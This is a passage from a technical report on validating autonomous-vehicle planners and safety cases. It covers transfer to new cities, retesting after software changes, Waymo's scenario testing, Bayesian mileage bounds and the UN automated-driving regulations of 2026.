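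| Planner | Familiar cities | All new cities | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human drive | 96.4 | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| CaRL (learned by trial and error in simulation) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 57.6 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 57.0 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned from human driving) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.5 |
| PLUTO (learned from human driving, plus rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 45.6 |
| PlanTF (learned from human driving) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 29.2 |

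CaRL, PDM-Closed and PLUTO scored within about a point of each other in familiar cities but up to 36 points apart in new ones. Comparing them only in familiar cities would have given little idea of which planner to use in a new one.

A planner can score lower without causing more crashes. CaRL and PDM-Closed each avoided causing a collision in 89.25% of the new scenarios. PDM-Closed scored much lower mainly because it covered only half the distance that the human driver did, while CaRL covered 83%. Scores also depended on how traffic reacted, with PLUTO's rising from 36.7 to 63.0 when other simulated vehicles could respond to the car.

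The scoring rules also had to change. Under nuPlan's usual limits, the recorded human drives in the new cities would have scored about 65 instead of about 90, because drivers there routinely pass closer to each other and leave their lane to give way. Canevaro and colleagues therefore relaxed several limits, for example halving the minimum time to collision from 1 second to 0.5. A criterion that suits wide American roads can fail good driving in Stuttgart, so a pass may not mean the same thing in different cities.

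The new scenarios also contain many more pedestrians and cyclists, and some take place in car parks. Part of the drop therefore comes from difficult situations occurring more often, and reweighting the old results could in principle have predicted that part. Reweighting could not have predicted the rest, which comes from worse performance in similar situations or from new kinds of situation. Canevaro and colleagues leave it to later research to separate the effects of road layout, crowding and local driving habits.

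Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested a planner in simulated Singapore scenarios after it had learned to imitate Boston drivers. It reached its goal in 42% of scenarios, left the road in 36% and collided in about 4%. The team then trained copies of the planner against each other on the Singapore map, without any recordings of Singapore drivers. After this training, the planner reached its goal in 87% to 94% of scenarios and left the road in only 0.9%. The same training on Boston roads helped much less, so the local map mattered.

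The 42% figure overstates the effect of the move itself, because even a planner that imitated Singapore drivers reached only 55% there. Most of the shortfall came from learning by imitation with little data. All the vehicles in these tests ran the same planner and received simulated object positions, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the result is ready for the road.

Some planners perform almost as well in a new place. *TerraZero* (2026) trained one by self-play only on maps of US cities, where traffic keeps right. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, it scored 0.747 for realism, against 0.748 for a planner also trained on Singapore maps. The paper attributes this to rewards for progress along whatever lane the car is in and to random variation in how the simulated cars handled. Realism measures similarity to human driving, not failure rate. But CaRL and the planners of Wang and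 colleagues also did better after training in simulation, so planners that learn from the results of their own actions may transfer better than those that only imitate human drivers.

Planners that learn by imitation are more likely to copy the side of the road used in their training data. In one test, a planner trained in Singapore kept left in Boston and caused a head-on collision. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trained vision-language models on data from countries that drive on the right and tested them where traffic keeps left. The models still described scenes fairly accurately, but they chose movements less well. Perception results may therefore carry over to left-driving cities such as London or Tokyo better than planning results do.

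*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) tested mirrored recordings from the United States as a way to prepare a steering network for driving on the left. A network trained only on the mirrored images misread the road. Training on them first and then on real left-hand driving worked much better.

Training on a little local data can greatly improve a planner's score in a new place, but the score can be misleading. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested a planner in three areas of Aichi, Japan, that were not in its training data. Training on 20 local scenes reduced the average sideways offset of its plans from 12.4 to 6.9 metres. They define the offset as the largest distance from the line of the starting lane, so a correct turn increases it and a car that barely moves keeps it low. One method achieved a low offset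 partly by planning to travel 12 metres in eight seconds.

Further training on three other nuPlan cities cut the planner's open-loop offset in Singapore by 35%, but its score in a separate closed-loop test there fell from 0.858 to 0.598. Li and colleagues conclude that better closed-loop driving has yet to be shown.

### Deciding what to retest before an expansion

Waymo has described its approach to new areas in general terms. Waymo (2020) tied its readiness decisions to the risks of a particular operational design domain. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the company applies the same analysis, with twelve acceptance criteria, to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says that for a new city the company compares the system's driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, retrains the software where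 necessary, and validates the result in simulation and on the road.

Comparing driving in this way is a sensible check that failure probabilities haven't changed, but a short local trial can reveal only large differences. Suppose a company drives 100,000 miles in a new city without an injury crash. The 95% upper bound on its injury crash rate is then 30 per million miles, about eight times the human benchmark of 3.7 used earlier, so the claim that the system is safer than a human driver in that city still depends almost entirely on evidence from other cities.

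Waymo's account of entering new cities doesn't list the tests the company repeats for snow, freeways or left-hand traffic, but the formula for the failure rate suggests where to look in each case.

| Expansion | What changes most | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring district | Exposure | Local traffic counts, and tests of classes that are more common there |
| Freeway | New classes, higher speeds | Merging, closed lanes, objects on the road, stopping from high speed |
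| Snow | Failure probability in nearly every class | Perception with hidden lane markings, braking and steering on slippery roads |
| Left-hand traffic | Failure probability wherever the side of the road matters | Turns, roundabouts, lane changes and local signs |
| New vehicle or sensors | Failure probability in nearly every class | Perception, delays between modules, braking and steering |

By this reasoning, expanding into a neighbouring district is the easiest step. In late October 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that within about a week it would add nearly 250 square miles across five areas where it already operated. Waymo's list of current and future cities includes several where the old evidence covers less of the driving, such as Minneapolis and Detroit, which have snowy winters, and London and Tokyo, where traffic keeps left.

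Regulators can require a new review of an expansion. California's DMV approved a wider operational design domain for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Waymo also needed the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to accept an updated passenger safety plan, which covered both a larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. It applied in January 2026, and CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records the approval on 14 August. When a company makes both changes together, it can be hard to tell which one caused a new problem. Driving the new vehicle in the old area first would help to separate their effects.

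Results after an expansion are hard to judge from combined figures. In September, Waymo (2026) reported 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists over 270 million miles in all its cities combined. If a new city accounted for 2% of the miles and had five times the crash rate of the others, the combined rate would rise by only 8%. Separate figures for each city would show the problem sooner, though they would be very uncertain for cities with few miles. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is the clearest published case of problems appearing after an expansion despite a good record on city streets.

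### Retraining one module

A software update changes the system but not the city. The recorded sensor data and scenario descriptions therefore remain useful, but many of the test results do not. Which results remain valid depends on which module changed.

| Evidence from the old version | After retraining perception | After retraining the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings and scenario descriptions | Keep | Keep |
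| Perception scores on recordings | Rerun | Keep, if the car still drives in a similar way |
| Planner tests with true object positions | Keep | Rerun |
| Planner tests with a perception error model | Refit the model and rerun | Rerun |
| Closed-loop tests of the whole system | Rerun | Rerun |
| Miles on the road | Count if the new version is no worse | Count if the new version is no worse |

Exposure can change too, because the car's behaviour affects the situations it meets. A planner that leaves longer gaps will probably encounter more cut-ins, so traffic statistics from the old version would underestimate how often they happen.

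After a change, engineers can often reuse more evidence for hand-written code than for a trained network. Bishop and Povyakalo show that their bound also holds when the classes are pieces of code instead of situations. If piece i runs xᵢ times in each use of the program and has run nᵢ times without causing a failure, the 95% bound is 3 × max(xᵢ/nᵢ). When a programmer rewrites the rule for stop signs, the count for that rule returns to zero. The other counts remain valid if the new rule doesn't change the inputs to the rest of the code. Retraining a network usually changes weights that it uses in every scenario, so the whole network's count starts again.

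*Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) builds on a method that turns failure-free tests of individual components into a conservative bound on the reliability of the whole system. A developer who replaces one component could keep the results for the others and test only the new one, provided the others still receive inputs like those they were tested on. A new detector that makes different errors breaks this condition for the planner. Discrepancy propagation can account for such a shift in inputs, but its bounds are usually too loose to support a claim of a low failure rate.

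Retraining a planner for a new place can also make it worse in the old ones. When Li and colleagues trained their planner only on the 20 new scenes, its average offsets in its four original areas rose by a combined 17 to 38 metres with most methods. Mixing in 200 scenes from the original areas kept the combined increase to 0.9 metres and gave nearly the same benefit in the new area. Expanding to one city can therefore require new tests in every city that will receive the updated software.

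Road miles are the most expensive evidence to replace. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* derives bounds for a system B from the failure-free operation of both B and an earlier system A, when there is evidence that B is at least as reliable. The strength of that evidence limits the conclusion. In the earlier example of 300 million clean miles for A and 5 million for B, suppose engineers were 90% sure beforehand that B was no worse than A, and expected that if it was worse, it would be ten times as deadly as the average human driver. After B's 5 million clean miles, they can be only about 94% sure that it is no worse. A's 300 million miles don't reduce the remaining doubt, which is whether they apply to B at all.

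Better tests comparing A and B can reduce that doubt before release, and limited operation can reduce it afterwards. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) examines how past safe operation can justify confidence in further operation. The rule for event-free miles gives a rough idea of how quickly operation can expand. If the true crash rate were at the upper bound after n crash-free miles, another n/10 miles would lead to 0.3 crashes on average. A company can make each stage longer than the last as its record grows, but it may have to return to a short first stage after retraining the planner or moving to unfamiliar roads.

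## Assembling the evidence into a safety case

A company deciding whether to start or expand a driverless service has to weigh scenario results, simulated failure rates, track tests and road miles, which it cannot simply add together. A safety case connects them with an argument. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA proposes a way to approve automated vehicles in its *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023). Under this proposal, a safety case report describes the vehicles and their operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the safety management. It must also contain a safety argument, which explains why this evidence is complete enough to support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

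### A short example

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city, on mapped streets with speed limits up to 45 mph and in any weather except snow. Its top claim is that version 12 of its software is acceptably safe for this service. The company defines "acceptably safe" to mean that the software has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets and does no worse than an attentive driver in any class of conflict. Five sub-claims support the top claim.

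| Sub-claim | Evidence | The link fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In conflicts that others cause, the car does at least as well as an attentive driver | Scenario tests in simulation | The tests leave out a kind of conflict that occurs in this city |
| 2. Simulated results match those of the real car | Paired runs on a track and in the simulator | The simulator hides a fault in conditions that no paired run covered |
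| 3. The injury crash rate is below the human benchmark | Simulated rate estimates, and road miles driven by earlier versions | The traffic model has the wrong exposure, or version 12 is worse than earlier versions |
| 4. The car stops safely if a part breaks or it starts to snow | Tests with inserted faults and simulated snow | One cause disables both the main system and its backup |
| 5. The company finds and corrects problems after launch | Incident reports, fleet recordings, and a rule for suspending the service | Dangerous events that cause no crash go unrecorded |

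Any premise in the last column can be false even if all the evidence is accurate. For example, the car may have passed 10,000 scenarios in a suite that contains no trams. The doubts also add up, so if the company is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, the probability that all five hold could be as low as 75%.

The top claim follows from the five sub-claims only with the added premise that together they cover every important way the service could hurt someone. In this example they don't, because none of them concerns what the car does after it has hit a person. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after hitting her. Adding a sixth sub-claim would fix this, but someone has to notice the gap first.

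HORIBA MIRA proposes that the manufacturer submit a safety case for the vehicle and the operator submit a separate one for its deployment. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) adds a monitoring phase after approval that uses data from vehicles in service to test the assumptions in the safety case. If the taxi company's fleet encounters pedestrians stepping out from behind vehicles more often than assumed, the company has to recalculate the crash rate in sub-claim 3.

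### Setting a pass mark for a scenario suite

Sub-claim 1 needs a rule for deciding whether the test results are good enough. The company can't require the car to avoid every collision, because some are unavoidable. A fixed pass rate such as 95% doesn't work well either, because the result depends on how many difficult scenarios the engineers included. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes two stages. A system fails immediately if it breaks any fixed rule. Otherwise, it is assessed on how likely and how severe its failures are.

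Waymo compares its car with a simulated human driver who faces the same scenarios. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe the test, which covers conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent braking or steering. The procedure has five steps:

1. Engineers list combinations of road users, positions, manoeuvres and road features, and remove those that can't occur in the operational design domain or can't cause a conflict.
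2. They check the list against police crash databases, recordings of crashes and near-crashes in ordinary driving, and Waymo's own test data.
3. They stage most of the scenarios on a closed track and record the sensor data. In simulation they can then move the other road users or change their speed to make the conflict more urgent. For conflicts that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those involving trams, they simulate the sensor data as well.
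4. They run the car's software and the reference driver through every scenario. To reproduce delays in the car, the simulator gives each module a running time that it stays within 95% of the time on the road.
5. They count collisions and serious-injury events in 35 groups of similar scenarios, and in two larger groups for conflicts with vehicles and conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists.

To pass, the car must do at least as well as the reference driver on both measures in every group. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5% in a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

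The reference driver is sober and already looking at the conflict. Its response time comes from data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road, and it responds faster when the danger develops faster. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever works best. No human driver can keep up this standard, because everyone looks away from the road at times. But Waymo chooses how quickly the reference driver responds, so it sets the difficulty of the test. It chose a stricter response time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

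Any car could match the reference driver in a group of very easy scenarios. Kusano and colleagues therefore vary the reference driver's response time and check whether the driver's collision rate changes significantly in each group. If it doesn't, they add scenarios to that group until it does.

Before Waymo started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, its software passed this test on more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that it passed but don't give scores for individual groups. If the reference driver collides in 60 of a group's 400 scenarios and the car in 55, the car passes, even though the reference driver may have avoided a collision in 20 of those 55. Waymo accepts this because no car could beat the reference driver in every variation. The result supports sub-claim 1, but it doesn't provide a crash rate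 for sub-claim 3 because the scenarios aren't weighted by exposure.

Waymo also checked the suite against its road tests. Its engineers reviewed 419 cases in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided. The suite did not cover 106 of them (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. This is a large gap, because the software would probably have crashed in these situations. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but Waymo would need to check the enlarged suite against new events to find out how much the additions helped.

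The evidence for sub-claim 2 is more limited. Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most scenarios the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one. Equal totals would meet the first condition even if the collisions happened in different scenarios. The real car may hit its target in these tests, so Waymo can use only soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist dummies. It therefore has no comparable check for the 52% of scenarios that involve other vehicles.

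Developers still have to use judgement when a system passes the test. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of Waymo's software had more collisions than the old one. The new version braked hard and early, whereas the old one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new version still met the criterion, and Waymo made no further changes because it considered the new behaviour more cautious.

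### Waymo's release decisions

Collision-avoidance testing is one part of Waymo's release decision, and the company's 2020 account presents it as one example among several scenario-based programmes. This testing does not cover broken sensors and other faults, which Waymo addresses through hazard analysis and hardware tests. Waymo also runs new software on large amounts of recorded driving to look for unknown failures.

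*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises how Waymo later organised these methods into something closer to a full safety case. Waymo sorts hazards into layers and defines acceptance criteria for each. The approach also includes a separate Case Credibility Assessment of whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy. It treats safety first as a property that emerges during development, then as an acceptable prediction, and then as confidence that grows steadily.

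### Combining prior confidence with clean miles

At launch, a company has few road miles with its new software but a lot of other evidence. Bayesian statistics can combine the two, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only a single belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the car meets its safety goal". Of all the distributions that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

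Let F again be the chance of a death in any one mile, ε the safety goal, and θ the engineers' prior confidence that F is at most ε. They want to claim that F is at most p, a less demanding limit than ε. After n miles without a death,

confidence that F ≤ p is at least θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the worst case, a good car only just meets its goal and a bad car is only just worse than p, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. To reach confidence c, the car needs

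n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues take p as the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and set ε a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence, the company needs 69 million clean miles to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million, although its "95% confidence" means something different, namely that a worse car would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. With only 10% prior confidence, the company needs 476 million miles. By the formula, the two methods require the same distance when prior confidence is about 49%.

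If a single death occurs, the company with 90% prior confidence would need about 1.6 billion miles by the general version of the theorem, compared with 435 million under Kalra and Paddock's method. The engineers' belief allows for a good car being almost perfect, and an almost perfect car would hardly ever have been involved in a death. In the worst case, the death is therefore strong evidence that the car is not a good one.

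Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a new software version or city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. The new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own if the engineers are 99% sure it is no worse, but about 170 million if they are only 80% sure. The second figure is more than the old version needed because the engineers no longer have 90% prior confidence that the version under test meets the goal.

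The method's weak point is θ, because it takes strong evidence to be 90% sure, before any road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Not every design has such a subsystem. Waymo's validation layer, for instance, is AI-based.

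### Why passes in one simulator are not independent

Simulation is another source of prior confidence, since a company can run millions of tests before launch. But passes from one simulator share its errors, so they aren't independent evidence. Suppose engineers are initially 50% sure that a car meets its safety goal, and that if it doesn't, it has a fault that makes it fail one test in 1,000. If the tests were independent, the probability of the faulty car passing 10,000 in a row would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005, and after 10,000 passes the engineers would be more than 99.99% sure that the car meets its goal.

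Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator hides this fault, perhaps because its wet roads have too much grip. The faulty car then passes all 10,000 tests with a probability of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1,

and the engineers' confidence rises only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

A million more passes would leave confidence at 91%. Mistakenly treating the tests as independent also causes errors in conservative Bayesian inference. With 91% prior confidence, the car needs about 60 million clean miles, but engineers who made this mistake would conclude that it needed none.

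A few tests that don't share the error can raise confidence more. If the fault would appear in one in ten runs on a real wet track, 30 clean runs there would raise the engineers' confidence from 91% to 99.6%. This increase applies only to that fault, and other simulator errors could hide other faults. In the taxi company's safety case, sub-claims 1 and 3 both use the simulator, so an assessor who finds an error in it has to reconsider both.

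### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, and they require a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the two legal instruments, which contain largely the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, such as Japan, South Korea and the EU states. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

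The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, roughly a month after the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the forum's documents and meetings, shows that the forum established the Global Technical Regulation on the day of the vote. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, supported it, and three abstained.

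That vote did not change US law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules and must give reasons if it decides it can't. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management, and is taking comments until July 2027.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to do | Where it enters the taxi example |
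|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited safety processes over the system's whole life | Sub-claim 5, and trust in the other evidence |
| Safety case | Set out claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | The top claim and the whole argument |
| Credible virtual testing | Show that simulators are credible, and document what each one covers and where its limits are | Sub-claim 2 |
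| Track and road tests | Test the system physically as well as in simulation | Sub-claims 1 to 4 |
| In-service monitoring | Monitor the vehicles after approval and report significant safety events | Sub-claim 5 |

Vehicles must also carry a data recorder. The duty to document each simulator's limits came in a late amendment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, and the manufacturer decides how to show this. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain their approach, but no approach is presumed to be better than another. Waymo's comparison with a reference driver would be one option. A British proposal also mentions approaches based on the car's behaviour. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found a similar weakness in earlier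 UN and EU rules, which used human driving as the baseline but left it unclear how to assess anything beyond accident statistics.

Under other draft guidance, collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), manufacturers can judge coverage by operating conditions, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, but no single one of these is enough. They must also find the cause of any crash during testing and, if the system contributed, show that they have dealt with the problem. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027 at the earliest (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026), so the first manufacturers may have to apply for approval without a final version.

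In-service monitoring is also at an early stage. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) called safety assessment of vehicles in use "conceptual, not yet operational". In October the European Commission presented research on warning signs that a company could monitor before anyone is hurt, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The research used recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because crashes are rare, an alarm based on such a measure would still go off far more often in normal driving than before a crash.

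### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Two voluntary standards cover some of the same material. Developers who follow ISO 21448 set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, search for hazardous scenarios and test as many of the known ones as possible. In the taxi example, this work would produce much of the evidence for sub-claims 1 and 3, but little for the broken parts in sub-claim 4, which are outside the standard's scope.

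UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. It lists topics the argument must address and calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. The taxi company could use it to look for missing sub-claims, such as the one about behaviour after a collision. Following either standard can strengthen an application under the UN rules but doesn't replace official approval.

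### Arguments or fixed tests

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the rules don't prescribe a single measure of performance.

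The main argument for a safety case is that it can cover more than a list of tests. Such a list includes only a tiny share of the situations a driverless taxi will meet, and developers can tune their software to it. A safety case can address trams in one city, snow in another, and how well the company responds to incidents. It can also accommodate new designs. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) praises the rules for not favouring any technology, although CLEPA represents suppliers who want to sell these systems. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones.

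The disadvantage is that the manufacturer writes the argument, selects the evidence and chooses its own version of the careful driver. The regulator may not see all of it. HORIBA MIRA recommends submitting a report on the safety case because the full version may be impractical to scrutinise. A poor assessor may only check that every claim has a document attached, without asking what is missing. Under the UN Regulation, countries recognise each other's approvals, so a poor assessment in one can affect others.

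Assessors don't yet have complete instructions. In October 2026, Britain pointed out that the new regulation doesn't say how to assess some of its requirements, and that some of its assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to reproduce and whose crashes are hard to trace to a cause. A safety case for such a system depends more on tests of the whole car. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

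Outsiders can repeat fixed tests, and a failure in one is hard to explain away. Regulators can combine approaches. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has said that its national regulation will follow the UN draft but add more detailed provisions. The UN rules also allow assessors to run confirmatory tests, which the draft guidance says can take place inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it.

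How much such tests reveal depends on who chooses the scenarios. An assessor who checks only a small sample of the scenarios that the manufacturer says its car passes, as in Euro NCAP's random checks, can miss wrong results. If the manufacturer's suite contains no closed freeway lanes, the assessor must add a scenario to find out how the car handles them.
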